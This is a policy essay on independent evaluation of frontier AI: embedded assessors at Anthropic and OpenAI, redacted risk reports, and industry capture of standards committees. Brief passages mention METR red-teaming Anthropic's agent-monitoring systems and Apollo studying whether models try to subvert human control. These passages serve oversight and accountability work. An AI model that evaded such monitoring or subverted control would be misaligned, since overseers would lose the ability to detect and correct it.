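An embedded assessor is an outsider who works within the company. METR tried this first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic began giving that access to METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders are supposed to read the unpublished material and report their conclusions. OpenAI set out narrower assignments for four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* the following month.

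| Assessor | Access | Scope | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, employee-like | METR's own risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions and delays; OpenAI must confirm what its staff say |
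| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions and delays; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Redactions and delays; reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

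The clearest advantage of Anthropic's terms is that they don't include a veto, which is the main point of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like." Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps an important subject out of the public report, since Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use long before a release. OpenAI's board committee on safety will still receive the complete version.

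Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it would have been a serious obstacle in a case like Boeing's, where several employees knew about the ten-second test. Apollo may at least say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

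In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He also thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. That comparison seems fair, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for the researchers whose models it examines, so they may make the models safer but give outsiders little to rely on.

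### What METR saw in Anthropic's private reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and lets METR read fuller versions. The differences between the two versions are the best evidence so far of what inside access adds.

In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend, known as misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher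 risk.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to believe that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in that report was true.

This review followed older terms than those in the table. It relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the veto power did no visible harm. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but a vetoed review might never have become known.

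METR found a similar gap between Anthropic's public and private reports when it looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate but left out how close to two the company thought the speedup was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

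Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR published its own study of the speedup on the same day, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report the redactions and list which kinds of evidence were missing.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full study. On December 4, 2026, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused because the information could speed up other developers, and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). His request is reasonable, because the worry about competitors justifies not publishing the evidence but is a poor reason for letting only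 one outside organization read it.

A more basic objection, made in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claim against a standard. Cotra argues that the field can't work out those standards if experts' judgments are published without the evidence behind them. Accountants can keep a client's books private because other accountants know roughly what an audit involves, but AI evaluators don't yet have that shared understanding.

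### Access as a favor

The case for embedding is strong, since outsiders could not have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring or the difference between its two reports. Apollo argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Risk also depends on procedures that outside tests don't reveal, such as whether anyone at the company reads its monitors' warnings.

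But a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Transluce must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed materials, and OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. The two also plan a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access. So even though Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, it has something to lose if the first report upsets OpenAI. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to retaliate unnoticed.

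Companies sometimes refuse to submit their models for testing. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute. The company may have had good reasons, and according to White's letter, it still works with the institute. But an evaluator that had planned its year around that model could not have compelled the company to provide it.

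So far, METR's published reviews give little sign that access has made it reluctant to criticize. An organization hoping to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence far from adequate. But the pressure to please a developer may grow once an evaluator has hired staff and built its reputation on the basis of that access.

The remedy is to give evaluators a right to access the evidence. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, proposed that the EU's code of practice require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Companies that sign the code are now asked to have independent external evaluators test their models, but signing is voluntary. Once audits begin in Illinois, an auditor can cite a law if a developer refuses to provide a document, whereas Transluce can only appeal to OpenAI's executives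 and board committee.

### Why biosecurity is harder

In biosecurity, the details that would let others check an evaluation may also help someone make a weapon. A good test of whether a model can assist with a dangerous virus needs questions about the steps where people usually fail, and correct answers to them. Publishing this material would show an attacker what to practice, and developers could train future models on it, which would ruin the test.

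The Virology Capabilities Test illustrates the difficulty. SecureBio and its collaborators introduced it in 2025 and kept the full question set private. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. An outside virologist who suspects that the experts did so badly because some of the official answers are wrong can't easily check.

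Secrecy also shrinks an already small pool of experts. Suppose 24 biologists are qualified to judge a model, and the developer clears eight of them to see the hazardous material. If five of the eight designed or ran the test, only three people can check it independently, and the developer chose all three.

A finding can also be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the developer. If a model gives workable instructions for growing a pathogen, nobody should publish the instructions, but the public should learn that the model gave them. A developer with the right to redact hazardous information will be tempted to remove both. Someone else, such as a biosafety officer at a public laboratory, should decide what to redact.

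Someone other than the developer can hold the hazardous details. Much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which knew more about the danger than Anthropic did, tested the company's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. The public then has to trust the government instead of the developer, which is a problem if officials want a particular answer. For biology, a public laboratory could hold the questions and answers, let two or three virologists from different institutions regrade a sample, and publish everything except the dangerous content. That would include the number of questions, how well human experts did, and how often the reviewers disagreed with the official answers. The laboratory should set this up before anyone needs it, since officials could not improvise a similar arrangement for the H5N1 flu papers in 2012.

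### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

An evaluator can be completely free to design a test and still be unable to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes *design authority* (control over what gets tested and how) from *infrastructure authority* (control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs). The distinction comes from a study of 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes.

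In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running a model. The report lists the Kenyan staff as authors, but that doesn't show whether they could have repeated the test or disputed its results.

The two kinds of authority combine in four ways:

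| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Others control most of the design | *Extractive collaboration*: contributes data or tasks to other people's work | *Execution without design*: runs tests that others wrote |
| The evaluator controls the design | *Dependent innovation*: can design a test but can't run or sustain it alone | *Constrained independence*: can do both, within its means |

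Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule, and the study could include only projects with enough documentation, but the pattern is consistent with the terms embedded assessors have accepted. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, but only for six weeks and on OpenAI's equipment and computing resources. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within a training run that the agreement specifies. METR has better terms at Anthropic but still works on company equipment.

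The study counts infrastructure as the evaluator's own only if a provider can't withdraw it at will. An organizer can apply the same test by asking whether the evaluator could still repeat its work after a damaging report. If not, the evaluator controls at most the design of the evaluation. A public institute could reduce this dependence by keeping a secure copy of each model it has to judge, although developers would worry about theft. For models whose weights anyone can download, an evaluator with enough computing power can already work without the developer.

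### Terms to settle before work starts

Evaluators have the most bargaining power before the developer announces their names. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work and requiring developers to explain any refusal. The terms below build on these recommendations and on the problems at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Question | Term to ask for |
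|---|---|
| Who selects the evidence? | The evaluator, from an index of all tests, model versions and incidents |
| Can the developer refuse a request? | Only with written reasons, and the evaluator may publish the refusal |
| Who chooses the staff? | The evaluator, subject to security and conflict checks |
| What can the developer redact? | Trade secrets and hazardous details, with an outsider to settle disputes |
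| Can it delay or block a report? | A delay of up to 30 days, and no veto over any report or subject |
| Can it end access early? | Only for a security breach |
| Who else sees the full version? | At least one public body |

The developer will have fair objections to some of these. For example, a flaw that lets attackers into its systems may take longer than 30 days to fix, so the agreement could let that detail be published later while the rest of the report comes out on time.

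The evaluator also needs the right to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, but often they can do neither. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model carried very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." If METR could only have answered "safe" or "unsafe," it would have had to endorse a weak argument or reject a conclusion it believed.

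The agreement should say what happens if the panel finds the evidence insufficient. If the developer may release the system anyway, it has an incentive to withhold evidence that might count against the system. For a high-risk system, a finding of insufficient evidence should therefore have the same effect as a failure until the developer supplies what is missing. A cautious panel could abuse this by always asking for more, so it should have to name the missing evidence, explain how that evidence could change its view, and decide within a fixed time of receiving it.

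## Running a standards committee that one interest cannot dominate

Even with all the evidence, an evaluator needs criteria to judge it against. For many AI systems, these will come from a technical standard, which sets out how to test a product or how its maker must manage risk. If the standard requires only a weak test, an honest evaluator can still pass a dangerous system.

In Europe, most standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. A working group of experts writes the draft. The group doesn't normally vote. Its chair, called the convenor, decides when it has reached consensus, meaning that no important party still has a serious objection. A larger committee of national delegations oversees the work. The draft then goes out for public comment, called the enquiry, and the national bodies formally vote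 on it. If a standard supports an EU law, the European Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Anyone may comment at the enquiry, but by then the working group has usually spent a year or more on the text, and commenters have to argue against choices the drafters have already defended to each other. Few people do the drafting. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five did the writing, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

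Attendance matters more than membership. Suppose a committee has 100 members, and 15 of them work for one company or its consultants. If those 15 come to every meeting and the other 85 come to one in five, a typical meeting has 32 people, and the company supplies 47% of them. The company doesn't have to keep anyone out, because most of the absent members are volunteers with other jobs.

### A letter about boilers

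In the early 1970s, two men used a safety committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) against a small competitor. ASME's boiler code was voluntary in theory, but nearly every US state had written it into law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long led the market for these devices. According to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, a firm called Hydrolevel then began to win customers with a new design that included a time delay.

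John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chair, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurance company. A lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that James and Hardin had dinner with other McDonnell & Miller officers and discussed how to get an answer from ASME that would hurt Hydrolevel.

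McDonnell & Miller sent ASME an inquiry, which Hardin helped to word, about whether the fuel had to be cut off immediately. ASME's staff forwarded it for a reply to Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee. The rules let him answer without consulting the other members as long as the reply was "unofficial," so he wrote that the cutoff should operate at once and that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the letter, on ASME's letterhead, to Hydrolevel's customers.

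When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME referred the complaint to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. He gave up the chair for the discussion, but the subcommittee largely stood by the letter.

Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law, although it had gained nothing and its leaders hadn't known about the scheme. The majority reasoned that the letter did damage because people trusted ASME's name, and that ASME was in the best position to stop its volunteers from misusing the name. The dissenters thought it unfair to punish a nonprofit that two volunteers had deceived.

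ASME had no rule to stop a person with a stake in an interpretation of its standards from writing it alone. It now has at least five people review each interpretation, publishes its interpretations, tells people they can appeal, and makes committee members sign a conflict-of-interest policy. An AI standard will need similar rules, because it will use phrases like "appropriate human oversight" and companies will ask what they mean. The answers could matter as much as the standard, and far fewer people will see them being written.

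### Filling the room before a vote

Steel companies took a more direct approach in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the electrical code that most American states and cities adopt, was considering whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. One of its expert panels had approved the proposal, which still needed a simple majority vote from the members at the annual meeting.

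Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US maker of steel pipe for wiring, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote, including salespeople, staff from unrelated divisions and an executive's wife. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, 70% of the other voters supported it (390 to 164).

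Indian Head, a maker of plastic pipe, appealed to the NFPA's board. The board found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them, and let the result stand. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company couldn't escape antitrust liability by calling its campaign political lobbying. The steel makers had a safety argument, since burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but their recruits hadn't come to the meeting to make it.

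The NFPA used to have no waiting period before new members could vote at its technical meeting. It now requires voters to have been members for at least 180 days.

Microsoft's campaign for its Office Open XML file format (OOXML) in 2007 showed that the same thing can happen in many countries at once. Some governments wanted to store documents only in formats that were international standards, and a rival format already qualified. Microsoft's format, described in about 6,000 pages, went through a fast-track ballot of national standards bodies at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. To pass, it needed support from two-thirds of the full members that voted and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

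In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted in August 2007, and the committee backed the format. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing help if they took part, which became public after the vote. Microsoft said the offer was a mistake that it had corrected. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted twice, not because companies had joined at the last minute, which the rules allowed. There was no time to vote again, so Sweden abstained.

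Opponents of the format, especially IBM, also lobbied hard. A company's business partners may also honestly prefer its product. The format failed in September, with 53% of the full members in favor and 26% of all votes against. A meeting in Geneva then had five days to deal with about a thousand separate comments. Several countries changed their votes afterward, and the format passed in 2008. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed without success.

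About ten countries had upgraded to full membership shortly before the first ballot. Many then lost interest, and the committee struggled to finish its other work because too few full members returned their ballots. ISO can demote members that persistently fail to vote, but that doesn't affect the ballot they joined for. A waiting period like the NFPA's would have stopped new members from voting on it, both in Stockholm and at ISO.

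### The random number generator nobody could explain

A committee can also go wrong because everyone trusts the member who knows most. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It was much slower than the others, and cryptographers had already found that its output wasn't quite random.

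The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator has a secret number, *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and publishes most of the result as its random output, then multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. Anyone who sees *sQ* should be unable to work out *sP*. But if whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *d* times *Q* and kept *d*, that person can multiply the output by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next secret number and every random number after it. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

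The NSA supplied the points. While the method was still a draft, a NIST cryptographer asked where *Q* had come from. The reply was that *Q* was essentially a public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had objected to generating it in a way outsiders could check. The standard kept the NSA's points. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible trapdoor in 2007, but NIST didn't withdraw the method in response.

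It did so only after September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards. The NSA has never confirmed that it kept *d*, but whether or not it did, a committee had accepted a number that its supplier wouldn't explain.

NIST asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, to review what had happened. In 2014 they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with academics, and seek the NSA's advice only if it could judge that advice and reject it when necessary. NIST removed the generator from its standard and in 2016 published new procedures that commit it to more openness, including about the NSA's contributions. US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

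Neither a waiting period nor a limit on votes would have helped here, because the NSA didn't need many votes. AI committees face the same problem whenever a developer is the only member with the data. If a company proposes counting a model as safe if it scores below 40% on a biology test, the committee should ask how the company arrived at 40%, have someone without ties to the company repeat the calculation, and leave the number out if nobody can.

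### Who writes the EU's AI standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. They cover systems the Act treats as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Most companies will check their own systems against them without an outside certifier, so the wording of the standards will often be the main constraint on these companies.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to take part, and found 143.

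| Who they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. One veteran of AI standards work described seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then realizing they all had the same line manager.

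According to the report, there is no reason to suspect bias in a count based on what people say about themselves online. That seems too confident, since consultants have more to gain from advertising their committee work than civil servants do. The Commission has put the true membership at more than 200.

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was still the majority. But a year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that the committee's own group on inclusiveness had begun in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

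The two counts may differ mainly over consultants. Even if everyone in the last row of the table worked independently or for a public authority, the non-industry share would be 65 of 143, or 45%. Counting the 24 consultants as independent raises it to 62%. A consultant who doesn't disclose their clients to the committee could reasonably go in either group, so nobody can say who has the majority until consultants name who pays them.

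The rules make it hard to find out whether experts on the committee share an employer. The online member list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings. Rules like this help people speak frankly, but they also hide cases such as seven colleagues who report to the same manager.

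In their own reply, attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC say little about who the members are. They point out that the enquiry is open to all interested parties, and that they have done more than usual to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. A better answer is who holds some of the key posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small companies also sell AI systems, and some of them may want lenient rules as much as Microsoft does.

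National bodies cast the formal votes, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch AI committee, and civil society held two of 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, which limits Microsoft's control, but still helps decide which points the delegation raises and how firmly it presses them.

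The European Ombudsman closed its inquiry on November 25, 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), it found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the process and reviews the standards before they take effect, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. In an earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman noted a gap in the law. The EU's top court has ruled that the public must have access to finished standards of this kind, but it hasn't decided whether the public must also have access to minutes and lists of participants.

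### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 was supposed to deliver its standards by August 2025, but by that summer it was clear it would miss the deadline, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and that none of the standards yet had legal effect. The EU has since postponed the rules themselves. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for the main group of high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for others from August 2028.

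Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the work. Companies that dislike the rules gain from a delay, but the best-documented dispute suggests another explanation. American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. Microsoft's representative had edited that standard and was also the editor of JTC 21's version. Other experts objected that it dealt with risks to the organization, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, so a company following it could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profits. The argument held up the work for more than a year. The Commission later agreed with the objectors and ruled the international standard unsuitable.

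So at least part of the delay came from refusing a text that suited industry. A committee with a fixed deadline will find it harder to refuse such a text, because the draft it is discussing is often one that a large company brought.

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay in October 2025 by letting small groups finish the most overdue drafts and allowing a standard that does well at the enquiry to skip the separate formal vote. These changes save months, but they give more power to the few people who write the drafts and remove a stage at which national bodies could object. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would speed up standards work and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

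Moving the work to another forum doesn't necessarily reduce industry's influence. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice until standards exist. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, but Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report that companies had their own workshops and that the process became less transparent toward the end. The final version dropped protections for whistleblowers but kept outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Torchio and Goodger still judged it an acceptable compromise.

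### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, tried to set up both the standards for medical AI and the laboratories that would test it. Its members include hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic and Duke Health and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In December 2023, several of its leaders proposed a national network of *assurance laboratories* to test medical AI against shared standards and monitor it in use. Two federal officials, one from the FDA and one from the health department's technology office, also signed the proposal. Both sat on the coalition's board as non-voting members.

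House Republicans objected in 2024 that this could amount to regulatory capture. Large companies would help write the tests, and hospitals that develop and sell their own AI might run the laboratories. A startup could then have to hand its product to a competitor and pay for the testing. The two officials left the board that year.

The coalition answered that it wouldn't run the laboratories itself, that the laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers, and that its members included startups and patient groups as well as large companies. It has since grown to thousands of member organizations. Independent laboratories could also help a rural hospital that has no data scientists and now has to trust the vendor.

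The disclosure rule is a real concession, though it is weaker than a ban on testing a competitor's product. The size of CHAI's membership is a poorer argument, because the NFPA had thousands of members too. The risk of domination depends on how many of CHAI's members take part in drafting and who employs them.

After the 2024 election, the Trump administration had no interest in endorsing the laboratories, and in 2025 the deputy health secretary publicly distanced the department from CHAI. CHAI partnered instead with the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals. They published joint guidance on the use of AI in September 2025 and planned to follow it with a voluntary certification.

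CHAI's loss of government support removes one route to capture, since no agency is likely to treat CHAI's verdicts as its own. But a hospital that needs accreditation may not feel free to ignore its accreditor's guidance, just as boiler makers couldn't ignore ASME. If CHAI's standards spread through accreditation, Congress and the public will have fewer ways to object to them than to a federal rule.

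### Quotas, attendance, paid seats and appeals

Quotas are the usual remedy for a committee with too many members from one side. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, expects no single interest to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. This limit works well with a rule that a standard needs two-thirds of the votes. On a committee of 15, where a standard would need ten votes, an interest with five seats can't pass a standard alone or block one that the other ten members all support, but with seven seats it could block any standard.

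A quota works only if members are honest about whom they represent. In 2006, the engineering society IEEE suspended a working group on mobile broadband after complaints that one company and its allies dominated it, partly through consultants who hadn't made clear whom they worked for. IEEE replaced the group's officers and later changed the voting so that each company counted once, however many people it sent. JTC 21 should require consultants to declare who pays for their time, and it should count a company's employees as one voice even if they sit in seven delegations. In Europe, the limit would also have to apply inside the national committees, because the votes come from them.

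The Commission has refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission says would exclude every AI provider and its knowledge. This is a good argument against banning conflicts but a weak one against publishing them, because a committee can include Microsoft's engineers and disclose who employs them.

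*Attendance rules* stop the kind of packing that happened in Sweden. A committee might let people vote only if they joined at least six months earlier and came to two of the last three meetings. But this rule favors whoever can pay for flights and staff time, and a company that plans ahead can easily meet it. A safer rule counts remote attendance and written comments, and excuses public-interest members who miss a meeting for lack of money.

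*Paid public-interest seats* deal with that lack of money. The EU already funds four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of about €366,000 a year for all the standards it follows, not only those on AI. These organizations can speak in JTC 21, but they can't vote. Funding also makes them depend on the Commission, so a grant should last as long as the project, and officials shouldn't be able to cut it because a grantee held up a draft.

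The right to a written answer would help public-interest members more than a single vote, which would change little among some thirty national bodies. If a public-interest member makes a reasoned objection, the working group should have to reply in public before the draft moves on, and the reply should go to everyone who votes.

*Appeals* failed in all of the older cases for reasons a better rule could fix. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the people it was complaining about. Indian Head lost its appeal because the board asked only whether anyone had broken a rule. People from outside the committee should therefore hear appeals, and they should be able to overturn a result if one interest dominated the process, even if no rule was broken. They should also have a deadline for deciding, or appeals will become another way for a company to delay a standard it dislikes.

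The EU has a form of appeal, since member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has published its reference, but trade unions and consumer groups can't. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard falls short. It had no plans to do so in February 2026, but even if it never uses this power, a committee has less reason to hold out for a weak text when it knows the Commission could replace that text with its own.

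*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a vetted group of independent researchers within the AI Act's institutions set the standards for testing general-purpose models. The group could sit within the EU's Scientific Panel. It could update a test in weeks, whereas a standards committee can need three years, and it would be much harder for one interest to pack. But it would draw on the same small pool of experts as every other panel, and it would know less than developers about how the newest models work.

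The independent group is the better choice for a high-risk subject such as biological weapons, provided developers have to hand over their data and answer questions. An open committee can work for hiring tools or hospital software, where thousands of companies have to follow the standard and many people know the subject. The committee should publish every member's employer and clients before the first meeting, cap each interest at a third, and have at least two drafters with no ties to a company that sells the product. The last rule is the most important, because five people will probably write most of the text regardless of who the members are.

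## Keeping the work within what the pool can do

Good criteria and full access to the evidence don't help a panel that has no time to use them. Suppose a field has 30 qualified biologists who can each spare 15 days a year to evaluate AI models, for a total of 450 expert-days. If a thorough evaluation takes 30 expert-days, they can do 15 a year. But if five developers each release four models a year, the panel needs to do 20, which would take 600 expert-days. These figures are invented, but they show how exhaustion starts and what makes it worse.

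### How exhaustion sets in

The panel is more likely to accept all 20 models and spend less time on each than to turn five away, because outsiders notice a missing evaluation but can't easily see that one was rushed. Each model then gets 22.5 expert-days. If reading the developer's documents takes ten of those days and has to come first, the time for the panel's own tests falls from 20 days to 12.5. The panel fills the gap with the developer's results and its summary of them.

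Then people start to leave, because rushed work is unsatisfying and the most experienced members get the best offers elsewhere. The table shows what happens if the panel keeps accepting all 20 models.

| Experts left | Expert-days per model | Of which the panel's own tests | Days a year each expert would have to give to do the work properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 8.75 | 24 |
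| 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

By the last row of the table, the panel has lost a third of its members and 60% of the testing time it had left. Its reports may look much the same, since the developer's results take up as many pages as before. A panel should therefore publish how many expert-days it spent on each evaluation, and how many of those days it spent on its own tests.

### How conflict rules use up capacity

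The discussion so far assumes that everyone in the pool can work on every model. If ties instead rule out half of the experts for each developer, the capacity lost depends on whether they rule out the same half each time.

| Who has the ties | Experts who can work on at least one developer's models | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 15 |
| Each expert is tied to two or three of the five developers | 30 | 15 |
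| Ten experts are tied to all five, and the others to one or two | 20 | 10 |
| The same 15 experts are tied to all five | 15 | 7 |

In the second row, recusal doesn't reduce how much work the pool can do as long as the organizer can match people to cases, because someone who can't judge one company's model can spend the time on another's. In the last row, half the pool never works.

A stricter rule can reverse this order. Suppose the panel also excludes anyone with a tie to a competitor of the developer under review. All five developers compete, so a single tie now excludes an expert from every case. In the second and third rows nobody is left, so the panel can't do any evaluations. In the last row the stricter rule changes nothing, and the panel can still do seven. An organizer therefore can't tell how many evaluations a conflict rule will prevent without first recording which developers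 each expert is tied to.

Experienced biosecurity evaluators are probably closest to the last row, because the same few organizations have tested models for several developers. One way to bring them back into the pool is to pay for evaluations from a common fund, so that testing a developer's model no longer creates a financial tie to that developer.

### How long evaluators get

Thirty expert-days may be too low an estimate. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took one person three weeks, or about 15 working days, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* it covered only some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, which comes to about 500 working days if they are there full time. That one assignment would take more working days than the hypothetical pool has in a year.

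The best-known figures on pre-release testing are from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but automated tests mostly find problems that somebody already thought to look for.

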